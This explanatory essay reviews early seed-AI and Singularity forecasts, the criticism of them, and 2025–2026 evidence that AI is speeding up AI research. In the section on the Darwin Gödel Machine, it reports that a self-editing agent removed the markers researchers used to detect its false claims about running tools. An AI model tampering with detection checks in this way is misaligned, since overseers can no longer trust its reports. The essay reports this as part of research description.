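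Vinge called one version of the last case the "Age of Failed Dreams". In it, programmers never learn to make good use of faster hardware, and large automation projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Demand for better chips falls, manufacturers stop improving them, and Moore's Law ends before it reaches any physical limit. In a happier scenario, the "Golden Age", the population falls peacefully and everyone enjoys a high standard of living for thousands of years.

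Yudkowsky might answer that these states are only very long pauses. Vinge expected that even the people of his Golden Age would eventually become something greater, perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years. This is a reasonable defence of the two attractors as a claim about the eventual outcome, but it doesn't help anyone forecast the next century.

A permanent crunch is easy to add to the formula. If each cycle has a probability s of ending in one, either because recovery fails or because progress stops for good, the eventual chance of AI is:

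a/(a + x + s)

If a is 0.3, x is 0.1 and s is 0.2, the chance falls from 75 to 50 per cent. Nobody knows the right value of s, but the argument for two attractors amounts to assuming it is zero.

### Dates with and without catastrophe

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is for the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome", so it forecasts when the Singularity should happen if no catastrophe prevents it. An unconditional forecast would also account for the chance that a catastrophe does prevent it. Vinge gave no probability for catastrophe, so his range can't be converted into an unconditional forecast.

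Suppose, for example, that from the start of 2000 a seed AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in each year that civilization remains intact. Without any risk of collapse, the median date, by which the chance of AI reaches one half, is 2020, which matches Yudkowsky's date for AI at the current rate of progress. The table gives the median date with a yearly risk of collapse, both if a collapse is permanent and if it stops all progress for fifty years before the same odds resume.

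| Yearly risk of collapse | Median date if collapse is permanent | Median date if each collapse costs fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 2020 |
| 1 per cent | 2023 | 2023 |
| 2 per cent | 2028 | 2028 |
| 3 per cent | 2042 | 2042 |
| 4 per cent | Never | 2060 |

A small yearly risk of collapse barely delays the date, but the delay grows quickly as the risk approaches the yearly chance of AI. If the risk equals or exceeds that chance, a permanent collapse is at least as likely as AI to come first, so the total chance of AI never passes one half. Recovery doesn't change the first four rows because nobody could resume work before 2050, and the total chance of AI has already reached one half by then. In the last row, recovery changes the date from "never" to 2060.

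"The date if there is no catastrophe" can also mean the date in those futures where AI arrives before a collapse. With a 3 per cent yearly risk, the median of those dates is 2010, ten years earlier than if collapse were impossible. The risk makes the median earlier without speeding up research, because it removes more of the futures in which AI would have arrived late, since those leave more time for a collapse to happen first.

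The Singularity Institute later built The Uncertain Future, a web application that treated these questions separately. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) described it as an alternative to the single storylines that famous futurists preferred. Users entered probabilities for matters such as how long Moore's Law would last, how much computing power it would take to model a brain, and whether a nuclear war or another disaster would interrupt progress. They could read experts' opinions beside each question. Many users found that their answers gave less than half of the total probability to the future they considered most typical.

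According to The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, users first estimated when human-level AI would arrive under "business as usual", with no catastrophe and no great boost to human intelligence. The program then adjusted that estimate for both possibilities. This resembles Yudkowsky's CRNS dates, but gives a range of probabilities instead of a single year.

The program also showed the chance that either AI or a catastrophe would have ended business as usual by a given date. This chance is less than the sum of the two probabilities, because both events might happen. If AI has a 40 per cent chance by some date and a catastrophe has an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 58 per cent, not 70.

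According to The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the simulation stopped when it reached AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070. It therefore left out Yudkowsky's scenario in which people recover from a war and try again. This is a modest omission for a forecast that ends in 2070, since a civilization that needed fifty years to recover would have little time left.

The program's designers pointed out a more serious simplification: it treated a user's uncertainties as independent. If technology in general advances faster than expected, AI may arrive early, but so may new weapons. A user who raises the chance of early AI for that reason should also raise the chance of an early catastrophe, but the program did not link the two.

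## How did the early forecasts turn out?

Nobody built a seed AI by any of the dates that Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute gave. The dates ranged from 2005, Yudkowsky's preferred target, to 2020, his most realistic estimate. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write passable essays and short pieces of code, but human researchers designed its successors.

The conditions attached to these dates do little to explain why the forecasts were wrong. No nanowar or other catastrophe stopped the research. The Institute had said that its guess depended heavily on funding, and it never had close to the $100 million that Yudkowsky wanted for a full effort. But other organizations spent billions on AI in the 2010s and did not produce a self-improving superhuman program by 2020 either. Their spending makes his CRNS date of 2020 look worse, because that date assumed no extra effort.

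The early writers also made claims about how AI would arrive, and some of these did better than the dates.

| Early claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A seed AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020 | Wrong |
| Nanotechnology arrives about ten years before AI | Wrong: nobody has built an assembler |
| Supercomputers match the brain's estimated power between 2004 and 2024 | Right |
| A small team with the right theory can build general AI | Wrong |
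| Programmers design the parts of a mind and write them by hand | Wrong |
| AI is especially well suited to programming | Right, though partly for other reasons |
| Human-level AI by 2029 (Kurzweil), superhuman intelligence by 2030 (Vinge) | Not yet due |
| Human-level AI takes many centuries or millennia (Aaronson) | Looks far too slow |

### The computers arrived on time

IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10¹⁴ operations a second, in 2005, within his forecast range of 2004 to 2008. The American supercomputer Summit reached his higher estimate, 10¹⁷, in 2018, between his dates of 2015 and 2024. Yudkowsky had hoped to run his AI on a Blue Gene machine, and one was ready before his 2010 deadline, but nobody had an AI program of the kind he planned to run on it.

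This supports John McCarthy's view that researchers lacked theory, not machines. But Moravec's answer, that more computing power can make up for missing insight, fits the next decade well. From about 2012, researchers made large gains by running fairly simple learning programs on much faster chips with much more data.

### Small teams and hand-built minds

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his forecast. He expected a small team of programmers to add a few deep insights to the published research, work in private for a while, and produce an AI able to reprogram itself. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel calls this forecast overconfident, because huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to progress since then.

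Even the supercomputer in the 1999 plan was expected to cost only a couple of million dollars to rent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training the company's GPT-4 model had cost more than $100 million.

One critic, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, described the AI industry of the 2020s much better than the Singularity Institute did, largely because he considered who could pay for the machines. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organizations, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He expected individual researchers to have the crucial ideas, but thought companies and governments would get hold of them and decide what the AIs should value. He also thought the dangerous systems would be the ones that could form close personal relationships with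 huge numbers of people. He did not say when any of this would happen.

Yudkowsky's argument that the basic design of a mind could be fairly small was half right. He pointed out that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, which suggested that the design need not be large. Garfinkel replied that the program might be short while computing power remained the main obstacle. Language models fit Garfinkel's description. A programmer can define and train a simple one in several hundred lines of code, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

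Yudkowsky's plans of 1999 and 2001 required programmers to write modules for particular subjects and code concepts such as "three billiard balls". In a language model, training replaces this work. The model starts out as a very large set of random numbers. The training program shows it a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words.

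Hanson came closer, because he argued that an AI would need a lot of content as well as a clever architecture. But he also praised Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and Garfinkel considers that project a dead end. Neither man expected a program to learn most of what it knows by predicting text.

### Programming

Yudkowsky was right that AI would be unusually good at working with code. By 2026, programming was one of the main uses of AI. But he had expected programmers to build a special sense for code into AI, and language models instead learned to program from the enormous amount of code people had published online.

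Lenat's point that a program can test an idea about code immediately has held up better. Developers now use this to train models, giving them programming problems, running their answers against tests, and rewarding the answers that pass.

### What became of Webmind

Goertzel had forecast a conversational program for 2005 and one that could modify its own source code for 2008, and these dates were among the first to pass. Just after the bankruptcy in April 2001, he described the AI Engine as three-quarters finished, although it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. He was optimistic again because one of his engineers had just rewritten the most important parts of the 750,000-line program in about 5,000 lines.

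The company had once employed 130 people, about 60 of them in Brazil. A partner at its first venture capital firm used to pitch it as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", meaning that investors would get rich if it built a thinking machine and would at least have something to talk about if it failed.

Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who had led the Brazilian team, then founded another company, Novamente, where they developed many of the same ideas. Some of that work became OpenCog, an open-source AI project, in 2008. Goertzel was still working on its successor in the 2020s, but neither OpenCog nor its successor has become a leading AI system.

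Goertzel's dates depended on finding new money, so the bankruptcy alone doesn't show that the design was wrong. The twenty years of further work are better evidence that he was not within two years of "real AI" in 2001.

His team first tried to have the AI Engine learn language from patterns in texts, an approach close to the one that later succeeded. When that failed, they turned to databases in which linguists had written out the rules of language. Modern language models do learn from patterns in text, but with better learning methods and far more text and computing power. In 2000, the team could not have known how much of their failure was due to scale.

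### From speeding AI up to trying to stop it

Yudkowsky changed his plans before most of his dates had passed, because he decided that his earlier proposals would have been fatal if they had made enough sense to do anything. He recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he came to this conclusion in late 2002, when he looked back at what he had proposed in 1997.

He had already accepted that an AI needed to be Friendly, but he had not slowed down, arguing that if careful researchers waited, careless ones would finish first. He now saw that even the best project available could kill everyone, because "I was not being graded on a curve". He resolved to go ahead only once he knew that it was safe. This meant admitting that he was not ready to write code, which he said meant losing a great deal of status among people trying to build general AI.

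Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought Yudkowsky would miss important things if he worked on safety without a concrete design for an AI. He also expected that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably not be the first to build one. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building AI sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good. Legg's prediction about timing has held up well, since companies have built powerful systems while methods for making them safe remain imperfect.

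The Institute, later renamed MIRI, was founded to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible, but it came to work mainly on the mathematics of safe AI. In January 2024, it announced that its priority would be to persuade governments to halt work on AI more intelligent than people.

Yudkowsky has disowned his early writing. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has called his writing from 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call".

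In a 2021 essay on AI timelines, Eliezer Yudkowsky revisited his 1999 estimates that seed AI would arrive in 2020 and nanowar before 2015, attributing them to "a certain teenaged futurist". He disliked using his own failure to argue that nobody else could do better. He also thought it unreasonable to criticize a nineteen-year-old for not giving a range of probabilities, because almost nobody did so in 1999. But he had recommended such ranges in *The Plan to Singularity*, and had given one for nanotechnology.

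On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all formerly prominent members of the Extropians list. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer is openly in favour of AI, Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He argued that nobody can see how today's language models do what they do, and that a superintelligence built the same way would kill everyone. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

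Max More emphasized the danger of not building advanced AI, since everybody alive is dying of old age and AI might prevent that. Other speakers preferred several imperfect layers of protection to Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. Mindplex compared the event to a revival of the old mailing list, but Yudkowsky had since changed sides. When den Otter urged him in 1999 to delay superintelligence, he answered that waiting was more dangerous.

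### What do the misses prove?

Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in 2022, soon after Yudkowsky began saying in public that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should not give this estimate extra weight just because it was Yudkowsky's. He thought Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. His two clearest examples were the early forecasts of nanotechnology and of a transhuman AI by 2020. He added that Yudkowsky had overrated his own technical work, including Flare and the theory of general intelligence. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky thought a very small team of brilliant people might succeed with an improved version of the theory.

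Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments. He compared the nanotechnology forecast to an old essay from school and listed some of his own beliefs from his school years, such as that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. He pointed out that the Institute had called its date for AI "only a guess". He also didn't think 2020 was an absurd guess to make in 2000, since computers might have improved faster and more talented people might have gone into AI. He read the range of 2005 to 2020 as roughly a 70 per cent interval, not a 90 per cent one.

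If Habryka is right about the range, missing it proves little. A well-calibrated forecaster misses 30 per cent of such ranges. Suppose that an overconfident one misses 60 per cent, and that at first the two possibilities seem equally likely. After one miss, the chance that the forecaster is overconfident rises from 50 to 67 per cent:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.67

The nanotechnology forecast is harder to excuse. Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, assuming progress kept its pace. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss only 5 per cent of the time with ranges like this. Suppose an overconfident forecaster would miss 30 per cent of the time, and that a forecaster is equally likely to be either kind. A single miss then raises the chance that the forecaster is overconfident from 50 to 86 per cent.

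Garfinkel also deliberately chose bad examples, which could make Yudkowsky's record look worse than it was. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty independent forecasts, each with 95 per cent confidence, has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong, and a critic could quote only that one. But Yudkowsky had organized his whole plan around the date of nanotechnology, so Garfinkel did not have to search through minor remarks to find that forecast.

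The comparison with a school essay is not very convincing, for the same reason. Garfinkel replied that few people that age decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone, found an organization to deal with it, and work on it for years. Habryka fairly pointed out that Yudkowsky no longer holds these opinions, but Garfinkel's complaint was that Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes over safety without drawing lessons about forecasting. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* supports this complaint, since it discusses the danger of the early plans but not why the dates were wrong.

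The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected instead that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that cautious people look better partly because they make few bold claims. He suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still taking his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but said this did not make his probability estimates more reliable.

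After the discussion, Garfinkel acknowledged that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's long experience with the subject against his record, and that readers could fairly call his main conclusion under-supported. He also said he should have explained how he found his examples. He had originally planned to claim that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, but dropped the claim when he realized he might not be able to defend it. He was also willing to remove an example about a later mathematical argument for AI risk. He still believed that the record showed a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

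### The wider record of AI predictions

Many people besides Yudkowsky got the date wrong. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute studied 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that Singularity Institute researchers had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the prediction gave a range.

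Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts (39 per cent). The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these showed a similar pattern.

Several forecasts made around 2000 fit this pattern. Yudkowsky's realistic estimate in 1999 was 21 years ahead. The midpoint of Vinge's range and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI were both 24 years ahead. The midpoint of the Singularity Institute's range was only 11 years ahead, and Goertzel's was only two.

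Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The authors were not surprised that experts did badly. People become good at judgements when they get quick feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received any. Experts can often estimate how long a large amount of known work will take, but it is much harder to predict when a missing insight will come. The authors asked how anyone would estimate the time needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem posed in 1859. Mathematicians at least knew exactly what they were trying to prove.

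The comparison with failed predictions is the weakest part of the study. It included only fifteen of them, and it left out nearly all the long-range predictions because their dates had not passed by 2012. The study also treated very different people as one group of experts.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, took a closer look at a later collection of 65 forecasts for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (Muehlhauser 2016). The collection had grown out of the Institute's database. Five forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists such as the Extropians list in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. These three groups supplied about 70 per cent of the forecasts. The futurists had read and argued with one another for years, so their dates were not independent. Muehlhauser suspected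 that searchers with contacts among machine learning researchers would have found a different set of forecasts, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from the patterns.

Muehlhauser also checked the common belief that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines. He found that the greatest optimism lasted from 1956 to about 1973. In 1962, for example, I. J. Good guessed that an explosive development in science would come in 1978. After 1973, most researchers were more cautious, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about programs for narrow commercial tasks. The collection contained only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec.

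Some of the most famous early promises were also less clear than they seem. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". The seed AI forecasts came from a small group at a time when most specialists avoided giving dates, so they were not simply another round of promises from mainstream researchers.

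Muehlhauser also found early remarks about how AI might work that have held up better than the predicted dates. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon suggested that tasks such as recognizing patterns might require a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described job. Groups of components would perform each function together, and he thought such a machine would be very hard to invent. Neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, largely work this way, which is one reason they are hard to inspect.

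## How close are the AI systems of 2026, and when is full self-improvement expected now?

As of December 2026, nobody has built a seed AI, but AI systems now do much of the work of building better AI systems. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, in the company's article *When AI builds itself*. They used "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and wrote, "We are not there yet." Their standard is stricter than Yudkowsky's 1999 definition, which left programmers to do most of the work in the early years.

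| Condition in the 1999 definition | December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It starts below human level | Met | Early language models could barely program |
| It understands its own code | Partly met | Models can explain the code that trains them, but not most of what the training produces |
| It can redesign its own architecture | Partly met | A model can propose a new design, but a company has to train a new model to use it |
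| Each gain helps produce the next | Partly met | AI has sped up AI research, but nobody knows how long the gains will keep feeding one another |
| Human help shrinks | Partly met | AI writes most of the code at leading companies, while people choose the goals |
| It carries on alone until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can create nanotechnology | Unmet | No system runs the whole process by itself |

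The condition about understanding is further from being met than it looks. Claude can read the program that trains a language model, explain it and find mistakes in it. But neither Claude nor its developers can read most of the numbers that training produces in the same way, and those numbers encode nearly everything the model can do. Today's models therefore can't trace their intelligence down to source code, which Yudkowsky expected a mature seed AI to be able to do.

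### Programs that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to the old idea of a program that edits itself. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described it in May 2025. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it is designed to rewrite its own code, but it tests each change instead of requiring a proof that the change will help.

The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model tools for reading and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent looks at records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then runs the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. The system also keeps mediocre agents, because some lead to better ones later.

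After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. A version in which the original agent made all the changes did worse. This is modest but real evidence of recursion, since agents that had improved were better at making further improvements.

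The program redesigned the tools around the language model, but it didn't change the model itself or the rules for choosing agents from the archive. It also had one of Eurisko's faults. When the researchers asked for fewer false claims about having run a tool, one agent removed the markers they used to detect such claims, much as one of Eurisko's heuristics had taken credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

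In October 2025, a group that included Schmidhuber reported that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would be. The group's Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chose agents by estimating the scores of their descendants. A seed AI needs this ability to get better at improving itself, and a high score on a programming test doesn't guarantee it.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves other programs rather than its own code. A person supplies code and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models suggest changes, the system runs each version, and it includes the best ones in its next request to the models. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up a routine used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

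That last result is a feedback loop, because Gemini helped to speed up the training of Gemini. But saving 1 per cent of a three-month training run saves less than a day. With gains that small, the loop would stop almost at once without other sources of improvement.

By 2026, gains on narrow tasks of this kind had become much larger. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Favaro and Clark warned that these figures depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they should not be taken as the speed-up of a real training run.

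Also in April 2026, Anthropic let a group of Claude agents work on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

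All of these systems relied on a score that somebody else had defined, so Lenat's point about quick feedback still describes where AI does best.

### A loop made of companies and people

Yudkowsky's seed AI would change its own code and carry on running. A better language model comes out of a much longer process:

1. Researchers, with help from existing models, think of changes to the training program or the data.
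2. They test the changes on small models.
3. They combine the changes that worked and train a large model on thousands of chips for weeks or months.
4. They train it further on particular skills, test it and correct its behavior.
5. Staff start using the new model to look for the next set of changes.

The original model helps to produce a new model that replaces it, but does not become any cleverer itself. People decide which experiments to fund, when to start the expensive training run and whether to release the new model.

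AI now does a large share of the work in this process. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

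Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Favaro and Clark described a test built from 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had made a wrong choice. They showed each model the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which had been shown how the session ended, then compared the model's answer with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

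The trend is informative, but the comparison with people is unfair because the researcher had made a mistake at every one of these moments. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

The steps that people still do can hold back the rest. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of a project fifty times faster and leaves the last tenth alone. The whole project then runs

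1 / (0.1 + 0.9/50) ≈ 8.5

times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already met an example of it: once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck, and the company now has Claude check every change as well.

This arrangement looks a little like UberTool, the imaginary company from Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky, whose tools improved one another in secret. Leading AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. But they employ thousands of people, buy chips from outside and have close competitors, so they are very different from the small team in a basement that Yudkowsky expected.

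### How much faster is AI research going?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

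The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

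METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but they thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of possible bottlenecks had also been removed. The public figures are fairly good evidence of some acceleration, but a reader who accepts that AI caused most of it is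 mainly trusting METR's judgement.

The unreleased internal models rule out a single jump when Mythos appeared with no change in the pace before or after. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, noted that the public models alone could fit that pattern. He also pointed out that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026.

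### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must be a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, but still less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up by a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

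METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said that it had. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed current models doubling the pace. Under the policy, expecting a doubling is enough. The announcement is therefore a forecast by people with unusually good information, and it adds little to METR's measurements of what has already happened.

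### What a doubling requires

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used a rough calculation to explain why a company whose researchers work twice as fast would not make progress twice as fast.

Progress comes partly from using more computing power for training and partly from better algorithms. Suppose that each used to supply half. To double the total without adding computing power any faster, algorithms have to contribute 1.5 units a year instead of 0.5, which is three times as much. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, then:

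speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiments)

If the number of experiments stays the same, tripling the speed of research takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier steps, Cotra put the range at four to nine times. She then raised her guess to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. By comparison, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models.

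The answer depends heavily on how much of past progress came from algorithms. A month later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. If 80 per cent of past progress came from algorithms, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. That would take about five times the labour, roughly half of Cotra's estimate.

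Reports from staff are a weak check on either number. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier survey of this kind for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. People also find it hard to judge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no sign that people have become better at estimating how much they help.

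### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the tasks that take people 27 hours, though it may finish the others in minutes.

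In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Forecasters have had trouble predicting this measure, and their errors have not always been in the same direction. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of 27 hours is quite close to her original guess, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

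Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* put the rate of growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reason was that much of the recent gain came from spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. That spending can't keep growing so fast once it makes up a large share of the total. By November there was still no sign of the slowdown.

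It is less clear what the trend means for self-improvement. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected to treating a chart of software tasks as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. In August, even the forecasters who had relied on the chart acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to fully automated programming, or whether any finite one would (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

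METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

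Other measurements have the same limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics. An AI that improves only on work with checkable answers could still speed up a great deal of AI research, but people would have to choose the direction of that research, which Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to do itself.

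### Current forecasts

Forecasts in 2026 are more carefully worded than those of 2000, but they still refer to different events. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers with no AI.
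- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually everything, and can automate all white-collar work.

The second milestone is close to what most people now mean by full self-improvement. The group's definitions are in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an AI system able to work as a research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet these targets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a forecast that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, made in May 2026.

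The table also includes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose revised view Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described along with his own.

| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | AI researchers, in a survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (even odds) |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
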